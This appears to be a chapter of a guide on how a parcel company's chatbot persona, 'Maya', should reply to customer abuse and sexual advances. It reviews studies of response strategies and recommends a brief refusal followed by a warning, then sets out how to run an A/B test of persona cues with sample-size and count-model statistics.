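Some customers will insult or proposition Maya however carefully the parcel company chooses her cues, so the company has to decide how she replies. Her replies are also part of her persona, because a joke or a hurt remark makes her seem more human than a standard refusal does.

Suppose a customer asks Maya to talk dirty to him. The company has eight main options:

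| Option | What Maya might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Give the delivery date and pass over the remark |
| Deflect | "Let's get back to your parcel." |
| Joke | "Muddy boots. Unwashed vans." |
| Refuse politely | "I'd rather not talk about that." |
| Rebuke | "That isn't an acceptable thing to ask." |
| Express hurt | "It upsets me when people talk to me like that." |
| Warn | "If you ask again, I'll close this chat." |
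| End the conversation | Close the chat |

### How assistants answered in 2017 and 2018

Voice assistants used to tolerate a good deal of harassment. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) describes how four of them responded to a reporter's sexual remarks. Google Home did not understand most of the remarks. Siri, Alexa and Cortana usually evaded them, occasionally answered with thanks or flirtation, and rarely objected. The findings led to a petition asking Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*. Amazon told Quartz that it had already given Alexa a "disengagement mode" that spring, with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that."

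In a 2019 report, UNESCO complained that assistants "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse", according to New Statesman. It advised companies to program assistants to discourage gender-based insults.

In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser ran a more systematic test. They wrote 35 prompts based on sexual messages that real users had sent to a social chatbot, then tried them on 11 general-purpose systems and six adult chatbots designed to encourage sexual talk. The commercial assistants often answered questions about their gender or sexuality directly. When the prompts were more offensive, they tended to give no answer, say they didn't understand or show search results. Siri was an exception and mostly told users off for insults.

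Chatbots that had learned from people's conversations were often incoherent, but some of their replies looked like flirting and others insulted the user back. The researchers had trained one of these chatbots on Reddit posts with the swearing removed, and it seemed to flirt too. They concluded that the apparent flirting came less from the training data than from how people interpret a reply in context. "Please tell me more about that!" is a harmless response to a complaint about a parcel, but it sounds like encouragement after a remark about pornography. The parcel company should therefore check how Maya's stock phrases read after a sexual message.

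These systems are outdated. A current language model can write any of the eight replies in the table, so the company has to choose which kind it should give.

### Which replies people find appropriate

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people to rate replies to harassment. They expanded the set of prompts to 109 and sorted them into four categories: questions about gender and sexuality ("Are you gay?"), sexualised comments ("I love watching porn"), sexualised insults, and sexual requests ("Will you have sex with me?").

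Researchers collected 2,441 replies from four commercial assistants, four older chatbots with scripted rules, four chatbots that had learned from data, and five adult chatbots. Then 472 online workers compared the replies and scored how appropriate they were, meaning how acceptable they would be in a workplace. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Gender and sexuality | Sexualised comments | Sexualised insults | Sexual requests |
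|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| No answer | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Joke | 0.44 | 0.40 | No examples | 0.43 |
| Rebuke | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Flirtation | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Polite refusal came first in three categories and second in the other. Its overall score was 0.48, compared with 0.34 for both flirtation and insulting the user back. Most replies between those scores were too close to rank reliably. Rebukes did better after insults than after questions about gender, which suggests that people want the reply to be proportionate to the offence.

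Among the 190 raters who gave usable personal details, those aged 45 and over scored jokes lower (0.31) than any younger group did (0.43 to 0.45). A parcel company serves customers of all ages, so a joke that amuses some is likely to strike others as making light of harassment.

Even the clearest differences were modest. Scores for each type of reply typically differed from their average by about 0.17 to 0.22, so many people must have disliked a polite refusal or accepted a flirtatious reply.

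The study doesn't show that any reply reduces abuse, because the raters were judging fragments of other people's conversations. To remove spammers, the researchers also excluded anyone who usually gave high scores to the adult chatbots' sexual replies. That was a sensible check, but it may also have removed the raters most like the people who harass chatbots. The ratings are useful for predicting how the public would judge a screenshot of Maya's reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser themselves argue that the real test is how users behave when they receive the reply.

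### Which replies stop people

Li and colleagues ran that test on their social chatbot on Alexa between May and August 2020. Over half of the offensive messages were sexual. When the chatbot detected an offensive message, it selected a type of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then recorded whether the user sent another offensive message, and how soon.

| Reply | Conversations with another offensive message | Average turns before it came |
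|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 92% | 1.0 |
| Asking "Why did you say that?" | 95% | 1.1 |
| Polite refusal and a new topic | 47% | 7.3 |
| Rebuke and a new topic | 47% | 6.8 |
| Sympathy and a new topic | 43% | 6.7 |
| Polite refusal with the user's name and a new topic | 41% | 8.6 |

Offering a new topic reduced repeat offenses by far the most. A polite refusal, which the raters liked best, had almost no effect by itself. The few users who didn't offend again after a refusal alone generally left almost at once, whereas those who stopped offending after the assistant offered a new topic talked for another 13 or 14 turns.

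Part of this effect may come from distraction, because the chatbot changed the topic with an easy question like "So, who's your favorite musician?" "I'd rather not talk about that" gives users nothing to answer, and "Why did you say that?" practically invites them to repeat themselves. But a company that wants the abuse to stop may not care whether users have reflected on their behaviour or just been distracted.

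The smaller differences are less certain. Using the person's name seemed to help only when the chatbot also introduced a new topic, and it could do this only with users who had volunteered a name, who may already have been more cooperative. Sympathy did better than an ordinary refusal by 3.5 percentage points, but the researchers caution that they hadn't adjusted that result for the number of comparisons they made.

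Rebukes that introduced a new topic did as well as polite refusals that introduced one. This helps with a concern Li and colleagues raise about their own results, that users may conclude harassment goes unnoticed if an assistant with a female voice simply moves on. A company can therefore have Maya object, provided she then returns to the parcel.

Other evidence on rebukes is mixed. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a study in which telling students off didn't reduce their abuse of a teaching agent, and another in which rebukes reduced hate speech on Twitter. The Twitter rebukes came from accounts that looked like people. Customers know Maya is software, so her disapproval may matter less to them, just as people in the shopping experiments felt less judged by an AI.

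The parcel company should also be careful about applying the Alexa results to angry customers. People chatting with a social chatbot have no particular task to finish, so they may welcome a question about music. A customer who swears at Maya because his parcel is lost is already talking about the parcel, and reminding him of it won't calm him unless she can do something about it. The results probably apply better to sexual advances, where the customer has changed the subject and Maya can bring him back to it.

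### Replies that express hurt

An assistant could also try to make users feel bad about what they said. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported how angry, guilty and ashamed they felt. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two.

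This is encouraging because other research has linked guilt to less aggression. But the experiment measured emotions, not whether anyone stopped being abusive. The participants were also abusive only because the researchers had asked them to be, a criticism Cercas Curry and Rieser made of an earlier study by two of the same researchers. Somebody who reluctantly insults a machine for an experiment may well feel guilty when it responds kindly, while somebody who does it for fun may not.

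"Empathy" can also mean very different replies. In Li and colleagues' version, the chatbot sympathised with the user, said it would discuss the subject if it could, and apologised for the disappointment. It didn't claim to be hurt, so the study doesn't show whether expressing hurt works. After a sexual request, this kind of reply comes close to suggesting that the chatbot would like to continue, so the parcel company would be unwise to copy it.

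If Maya replies "That really hurt my feelings", she seems more human just after a customer has insulted her. A customer who swore without thinking may feel ashamed and stop, but one who wanted a reaction has got it and learned which remark produced it. The reply also makes Maya seem able to feel humiliation, which, as argued earlier, is what humiliating someone requires. Nobody has counted how many customers would respond in each way, so a company that tried this reply would be taking a risk based on little evidence.

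Expressing hurt also claims a feeling that nobody at the company can show Maya has, and it can reinforce a stereotype if the persona is female. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite Sheryl Brahnam's argument that female agents' replies often fit one of three stereotypes: the victim who puts up with abuse, the aggressive woman who hits back, and the innocent who doesn't understand what was said. Expressing hurt could make Maya look like the victim, while a brief refusal avoids all three stereotypes.

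Not reacting to abuse may also encourage it. Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Mitsuku, told Dimitropoulos that he doesn't believe chatbots can suffer abuse, yet he took steps to protect his own. He thought Mitsuku's stoicism had encouraged bullies. This is one developer's impression, with no comparison group, but it fits the Alexa results, in which users nearly always repeated themselves after a refusal that didn't change the subject. Mitsuku might have discouraged abuse more by changing the subject or setting a limit than by expressing feelings.

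Robots can also answer sexist remarks with an argument. In 2021, the roboticist Katie Winkle and her colleagues showed school students videos of a female robot that encouraged girls to study robotics and received a sexist insult. They compared several replies, including one that explained why the remark was wrong, and found that challenging such remarks could make the robot more credible to girls and reduce gender bias among boys. The students were watching the exchange, so this is evidence about bystanders and not about the person who made the remark. It could matter to a school, where others can hear the exchange. But a parcel company's customers chat with Maya alone, and arguing about sexism would give a provocative customer plenty to reply to.

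### Ending the conversation

Some companies let an assistant end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models do this in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the feature was mainly part of the company's exploratory work on AI welfare, which considers whether AI systems have interests that people can harm. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it wanted measures with few drawbacks that would reduce the risk in case it does.

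Anthropic pointed to tests before Claude Opus 4's release in which the model preferred not to take part in harmful tasks, showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. This mostly happened when users persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. These observations of behaviour can't establish whether the model felt anything.

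Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat if somebody may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Afterwards, the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced this rule on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. The company says the rule is for extreme cases in which people are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose, and that it doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing.

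The policy allows Anthropic to suspend people for breaking any of its rules, but Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, quotes the announcement as saying that ending chats "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism". Headlines suggested that rude users would lose their accounts, but Wojcik looked for reports of this happening under the new rule in late November and found none.

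If the parcel company builds Maya on Claude, the policy applies to its customers too, because it covers the end users of other companies' products. The policy also bans sexually explicit content, including requests for it. But the announcement mentions Claude ending chats only in the Claude.ai chat service and Claude Code, so the company should assume it has to build its own way of closing a chat.

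Letting the assistant close chats would also need its own justification. Anthropic introduced the feature for the model's possible benefit and hasn't shown that it makes users less abusive. Closing a chat stops the abuse there, but a user who can open another one straight away may carry on in the new chat. Some may even show off a closed chat, as people do with successful jailbreaks.

For a company, the main danger is cutting off somebody who needs help. The man who swore at Maya still needs help with his lost parcel. Even the accurate classifier in the earlier example was right in only about 16% of its flags, so if Maya closed a chat at the first flag, most of the people she cut off would have done nothing wrong. The parcel company should therefore act only on a narrow list of clear cases, as Li and colleagues did, give a warning before closing a chat, and always tell the customer how else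 to get help.

### Whether abuse carries over to people

A company might want to discourage abuse of its assistant even if the assistant can't be harmed, because people who get used to abusing a humanlike chatbot might treat other people worse. The philosopher Blay Whitby raised this kind of concern in 2008. He asked whether it is acceptable to treat humanlike machines in ways that would be wrong with people, how much abuse society should allow before censuring the abuser, and whether designers should try to prevent it. He called for a debate and wanted professional codes of conduct to address these questions, but he had no experiment showing that the harm occurs.

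In 2024, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano proposed that people who credit an AI with consciousness, even without meaning to, use the same mental habits with it that they use with other people. Practising those habits on the AI could then change how they treat people, for better or worse. If that's right, the risk should be greatest with assistants that seem to have minds, so a text-only chatbot would be safer than Maya.

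The account is plausible, but a later experiment by the same researchers gives it only limited support. They randomly assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks or to play word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the experiment didn't control how humanlike people found it, and people who felt attached to the chatbot may have been more likely to say it had an effect. The experiment also involved ordinary conversation, not abuse.

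Arguments for carry-over are often based on weaker evidence. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser cite *The Media Equation*, but its experiments tested whether people apply their social habits to machines, so they don't show that habits learned with machines affect how people treat each other. They also cite a 2015 American Psychological Association review of violent video games, which linked the games to aggression but found too little evidence to link them to criminal violence. Insulting a parcel assistant also differs from playing a game, because the customer is usually angry about something real.

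There is also reason to doubt the opposite argument, that an assistant might protect staff by giving customers something harmless to shout at. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman, people who hit a punchbag while thinking about somebody who had annoyed them ended up angrier and more aggressive than people who sat quietly. A customer who spends ten minutes swearing at Maya may therefore be no calmer when he reaches a member of staff.

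The parcel company could learn more from its own transfers to human agents than from this literature. It could randomly vary Maya's replies to insults and compare how politely customers then speak to the agents who take over. This would measure only a short-term effect, but it's the one the agents have to deal with. Until there is clearer evidence, a company shouldn't justify its choice of reply by claiming that it protects the public.

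People seem to regard the abuse of machines as wrong in itself. Participants in Bartneck and Keijsers' video experiment, described earlier, condemned it about as strongly as the abuse of a human. They might have been thinking of the victim, or of what the abuse revealed about the abuser. Either way, a customer who sees a screenshot of Maya flirting back with a harasser may well think badly of the company.

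The same experiment also gives a reason not to let the assistant retaliate. When the victims fought back, participants judged the robot victim more harshly than the human one, mainly because they saw its response as more abusive. The videos showed physical fights, so the result may not apply fully to verbal retaliation. But it agrees with the crowd ratings, in which insulting the user back was rated lowest overall, and with the car dealership experiment, in which a chatbot that blamed its users received the most abuse.

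### Three replies for Maya

The company's best choice is to have Maya refuse briefly and return to the customer's business. If the customer persists, Maya should give a warning and then close the chat. Maya should use much the same words every time, so that customers have little to gain from trying new insults.

This plan can fail in ways that a count of abuse wouldn't show. If fewer customers repeat an insult but more leave without getting an answer, Maya's replies are driving customers away. If many of the customers Maya warns were quoting somebody or swearing about the van, the company is detecting abuse too broadly. If customers repeatedly trigger the warning and then stop just before Maya closes the chat, some are probably treating the limit as a game.

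If a customer calls Maya a useless idiot, she could reply, "Please keep this about your delivery. Your parcel is at the depot and is due on Thursday. Would you like someone from the depot to ring you?" The first sentence objects without starting an argument, and the question gives the customer something useful to answer. If she gave the customer a wrong date earlier, she should correct it first. She doesn't claim to be hurt or keep apologising. The company should offer the call only if somebody will make it.

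**A first advance.** If a customer asks whether Maya is single, she could reply, "I'm an automated assistant, so I can only help with deliveries. Do you want a text when your parcel is on its way?" He may have been joking or curious, so a warning would be excessive. The reply is true, and it closes the subject and introduces a new one. Changing the subject is what made the difference on Alexa. The reply also avoids a joke, which older customers might dislike and others might take as flirting. The company should check whether Maya's previous message invited the question.

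If he makes another advance, such as asking what Maya is wearing, she could reply: "I won't answer personal or sexual messages. If you send another, I'll close this chat. You can still track your parcel on our website or call us." This firmer reply is proportionate because he has already had a polite refusal. No study described here tested whether such a warning works, but it is fair to tell him what will happen and how to get help afterwards. If he sends another, Maya should close the chat without further comment, because otherwise he would learn that he can ignore her warnings.

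## Testing a persona before release

The published studies conflict too much for the parcel company to predict how its customers will treat Maya. It can find out by randomly assigning customers to different versions of the assistant and recording what they do. The test needs far more people than most of the published experiments had, and several things can make a harmless cue look harmful or hide the effect of a harmful one.

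### Four versions of one assistant

Suppose the company wants to know about Maya's photograph and her small talk. It could build four versions:

| | No small talk | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a van | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Photograph of a young woman | Version 3 | Version 4 |

This is a factorial design, which combines every setting of one cue with every setting of the other. All four versions keep the name Maya, use the same language model and delivery records, and can take the same actions. Half the customers see the photograph, and half of each group get the small talk, so every customer counts towards both comparisons. The design can also show whether the cues interact, for example whether small talk attracts flirting only when it seems to come from a young woman.

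*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* used the same layout, but one of its two factors combined the chatbot's name, picture, informal tone and response speed. It could show that the combination made the chatbot seem more human, but not which part did so. To avoid this problem, the company should change one thing per factor.

Testing only two settings can also miss what happens between them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave people one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. People liked the moderately warm versions best. So if a persona that makes constant small talk tests badly, one that only gives a single friendly greeting might still do well.

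Before involving customers, the company should check that the versions don't differ in other ways. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, replayed the same 100 scripts of user messages to three models under several personas, so differences in the replies couldn't be due to differences in what users wrote. The company could do this with old customer messages, including rude ones, after removing personal details. All four versions should give the same delivery dates and refuse the same requests.

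Testing should cover long conversations as well as short ones. Reani, Zhang and Tian told three models to adopt a cold persona, but over 100 exchanges the language of all three became more empathic, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Few chats about a parcel last that long, but the drift could matter for an assistant that people use all day.

The company also needs to know whether people notice the cues. Kirk and colleagues tested their versions on 297 people before the main trial. The company could ask a separate group of paid participants how humanlike each version seems and how much it seems to think and feel. Using a separate group avoids prompting real customers to wonder about Maya's mind or asking people who have just insulted her.

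That check needs a fair number of people too. In *Humanlike AI Design*, changing one factor moved the humanlike rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and ratings in the paper's first study had a standard deviation of about 1.2. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, which here is 16 × (1.2 ÷ 0.2)², or 576. If the ratings don't change, the live test can't show much about the effect of humanlikeness. It might still be worth running, because the photograph could attract sexual advances by suggesting a gender.

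### Outcomes, customers and messages

Before the test starts, the company should choose its three main outcomes: the shares of customers who, at least once, verbally abuse the assistant, make a sexual advance or engage in adversarial probing. It should also write down the labelling rules, the end date and the smallest increase it would act on. Testing two cues on three outcomes gives six comparisons. If neither cue had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. Stopping the test as soon as a result looks significant makes false alarms even more likely.

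Random assignment matters because different assistants attract different people. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of users' opening messages containing harassment, sent before the model had replied, ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another. After the models had replied, the range was narrower, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to have come from who used them and what those users had planned to type.

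The company should assign customers to versions by account, so that someone who returns gets the same version. It should also analyse the results by customer, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) shows how much this resemblance increases the variance of the average. If everyone sends *m* messages and the correlation between one person's messages is *ρ*, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the messages were independent. With eight messages per customer and a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.4 times as large, so an average over 30,000 messages is only as precise as one over 12,500 independent messages.

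Treating a user's sessions as independent can produce false findings. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a test sized on that assumption gave false positives 11.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also describe a real experiment that needed four weeks, rather than the one week given by the usual calculation, once they allowed for the correlation between a user's sessions.

It isn't clear whether a few users send most of the abuse that chatbots receive. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that only 3.1% of the accounts that comment on Reddit ever posted a toxic comment. But *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that moderately toxic users, rather than the most extreme ones, posted the largest share of toxic tweets. Both studies concern abuse between people. The company should plan for abuse to come mostly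 from a few customers, since they could distort its results. If 1% of 30,000 messages are abusive, one customer who sends another 100 insults raises the number of abusive messages from 300 to 400.

A customer who sends many abusive messages has much less influence on the share of customers who are abusive than on the rate per message, because he counts only once in that share. The company should still report the rate per message and the number of abusive messages per customer, which shows how much abuse staff will have to read. Zhou and colleagues suggest relying on a total per user if a change, such as adding small talk, affects how much people use the service.

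### Analysing rare, clustered counts

The three main outcomes are easy to analyse because each customer either showed the behaviour or didn't. The company can compare two percentages, or use logistic regression to estimate how each cue changes the odds of the behaviour.

The number of abusive messages needs a different model, and Poisson regression has the weaknesses described earlier. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta-analysis* points out another weakness, which is that one event can change the chance of the next. A customer who has just insulted Maya may well do it again. Horton, Kim and Saitz (2007), in *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption*, found that standard Poisson models fitted drinking data badly. Drinking resembles abuse in that a minority of people account for much of it.

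Negative binomial regression, with one row of data per customer, is a better starting point. For the four versions of Maya, the model is:

log(expected abusive messages) = *a* + *b*₁ × photo + *b*₂ × small talk + *b*₃ × photo × small talk

Photo and small talk are each 1 if the version has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If *b*₁ is 0.18, the photograph multiplies the expected number of abusive messages by about 1.2 when there is no small talk. The last term shows whether the photograph's effect changes when Maya also makes small talk. Adding log(messages) to the right-hand side, as in the Cleverbot example, makes the model compare rates of abusive messages rather than totals.

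Some customers would never insult a chatbot, so the data can contain even more zeros than a negative binomial model predicts. A zero-inflated model treats these customers as a separate group. It is worth trying if the negative binomial model fits badly, but it is harder to explain to whoever makes the decision.

To compare rates per message directly, the company needs a margin of error that accounts for some people sending several messages. Economists usually calculate cluster-robust standard errors, while technology companies often use the delta method. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021) prove in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* that the two methods give the same result, so the company can use whichever its software offers.

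### How many customers the test needs

Suppose 10% of customers abuse the version with the van, and the company wants to know if the photograph raises this to 12%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Zhou and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of customers in each arm:

*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

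Here *p* is the average of the two rates (0.11) and *d* is the difference between them (0.02). The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 3,840 customers in each arm. The table lists the sample sizes for other differences.

| Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue | Customers in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
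| 10% | 15% | 690 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,700 |

An arm here means everyone who sees the photograph, or everyone who doesn't. Each arm needs about 3,840 customers and covers two of the four versions, so each version needs about 1,920. The same 7,680 customers can also be used to test the small talk, but detecting whether small talk changes the photograph's effect by two points would take about four times as many. Using a stricter significance threshold of 1.67% for each test, to allow for the three outcomes, raises the requirement to about 5,120 in each arm.

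A company with 1,000 new customers a month would need nearly eight months to reach 7,680, so a small business may be unable to answer the question by itself. It would do better to choose the plainer cue unless it has a good reason not to.

The calculation also affects how to read the published experiments. With 100 people in each arm, a study has about a 7% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 12%. If it found 10% in both arms, the result would still be compatible with anything from an eight-point fall to an eight-point rise. The same caution applies to Brendel and colleagues' null result with error-free chatbots, which came from 175 participants in total. *Humanlike AI Design* handles this problem better in its analysis of trust, using an equivalence test to show that any difference was smaller than a limit the researchers had set.

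Small studies that do find an effect can mislead too, by exaggerating it. With 100 people in each arm and a rate of 10% in one arm, the rate in the other has to reach about 20% before the difference is statistically significant. If the true increase is two percentage points, any significant increase the study finds will be at least about five times too large.

### How the test can mislead

A short test probably overstates how much customers will flirt with and probe a persona in the long run, because some will play with a new one for a few days and then lose interest. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) lists big changes among those most prone to this novelty effect, since users explore them at first. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points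 more engaging by the twentieth. If Maya's charm restrains angry customers only at first, a short test will understate how often they insult her later.

Effects can also grow over time. Li and colleagues found that the warm persona on Agnes AI increased chat rounds by 16% in the first six days, 56% in the next six and 48% in the last six. The company should compare customers' first chats with their later ones, and keep the test running if the difference is still changing. However, many people use a parcel assistant only a few times a year, so their first reactions may matter most.

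Paid participants want their payment and know that researchers will read their messages, so they are likely to behave well with every version. This lowers the rate of abuse in each arm and usually shrinks the difference between arms, which makes a cue look safer than it is. The company can use paid participants to check whether Maya seems human, but it needs to test her with real customers to learn whether customers insult her.

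**Changes in refusals.** If Maya's small talk makes the model refuse more requests, the test will overstate how much abuse the small talk itself causes. In Zeng and colleagues' logs, the odds of a hostile message were nearly twice as high after a refusal, even after adjusting for features such as conversation length. Hostile messages also followed 3.16% of apologies, compared with 1.66% of other replies. These are only associations, since difficult requests could lead to both refusals and anger. If small talk makes the model refuse fewer requests, the test will understate the abuse it causes, and Maya may seem to calm people when she is actually granting more of their requests.

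Customers who leave early can bias the test, because an angry customer who closes the chat can't send any more abuse. If angry customers leave Maya sooner than they leave the plain version, the test will understate the abuse she provokes, and if they leave the plain version sooner, the test will overstate it. The company should include everyone it assigned to either version, even people who left after one message, and report how many left without an answer. Measuring abuse per message doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people who stay may be calmer.

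**Classifier errors.** If the classifier wrongly flags more messages to Maya than to the plain version, as suggested earlier, Maya will look worse than she is. The choice of classifier can also change the results considerably. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, one classifier flagged toxic user messages in 6.8% of conversations and another in 9.7%. People who check samples by hand shouldn't know which version each message came from, unless the wording gives it away. Li and colleagues checked their intent labels this way and found error rates of 16.3% with the warm persona and 16.0% with the plain one. Such similar rates are reassuring, but the company would have to check false alarms and missed abuse separately.

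### Customers' consent and the staff who read the logs

Customers should be able to find out that the company tests different versions of its assistant and that staff may read their chats. The notice must be the same for every version, because it may make people more polite. The company shouldn't deliberately give real customers wrong dates to test how they react to errors. It should instead recruit people who have agreed to take part, and tell them afterwards what it did. Testing a very warm assistant over several weeks needs more care, because people may become attached to it. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare throughout.

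A consent checkbox isn't enough to protect customers. WildChat's users agreed twice to let researchers collect and publish their conversations, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* questions how many read or fully understood the agreement. Automatic anonymisation also left some users' sensitive information in the data. Parcel chats contain names, addresses and times when nobody is at home. The company should remove these details before anyone labels the messages, restrict who can see the originals, and set a date for deleting them. It can keep the counts for longer. Zeng and colleagues published their code and summary tables but withheld the text of flagged messages.

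Staff still have to read the abuse, and some of them may be young women reading sexual remarks addressed to a young woman. The company should tell staff what the work involves and let them refuse it without penalty. It can also have them read samples instead of whole logs, limit their hours, offer support, and mix in ordinary messages, which also helps keep labellers from expecting abuse in everything they read. Staff also need someone they can alert immediately if a customer threatens a driver or seems to be in danger, because labelling the message won't get anyone help.

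### Keeping, changing or dropping a cue

The company should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees the results. In the table below, a change is "clear" if its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. The "margin" is the smallest increase the company would act on, which might be two percentage points for insults and less for sexual advances. The company can reasonably require less evidence to drop the photograph than to drop a feature that helps customers find their parcels.

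| Result for one cue | Decision |
|---|---|
| Clear rise in any of the three outcomes, with no benefit to customers | Drop it |
| Clear rise in sexual advances and an equal fall in insults | Change it, for example by replacing the photograph, and test again; drop it if the advances do more harm |
| Clear rise only when the other cue is present | Drop whichever of the two is less useful |
| Clear rise only after the assistant makes an error | Keep it for tasks the assistant does reliably; remove it from the rest |
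| More abusive messages per customer, but no higher rate per message and no more abusive customers | Keep it if the longer chats help people; otherwise shorten them |
| Clear rise that is shrinking when the test ends | Extend the test before deciding |
| No clear change, and the whole interval is below the margin for all three outcomes | Keep it if customers benefit from it |
| No clear change, but the interval includes a rise larger than the margin | Treat the result as unknown; extend the test or use the plainer version |
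| Less abuse, but more customers leave without an answer | Change it, because it may be driving people away |
| Less abuse, and customers get answers as often as before | Keep it |
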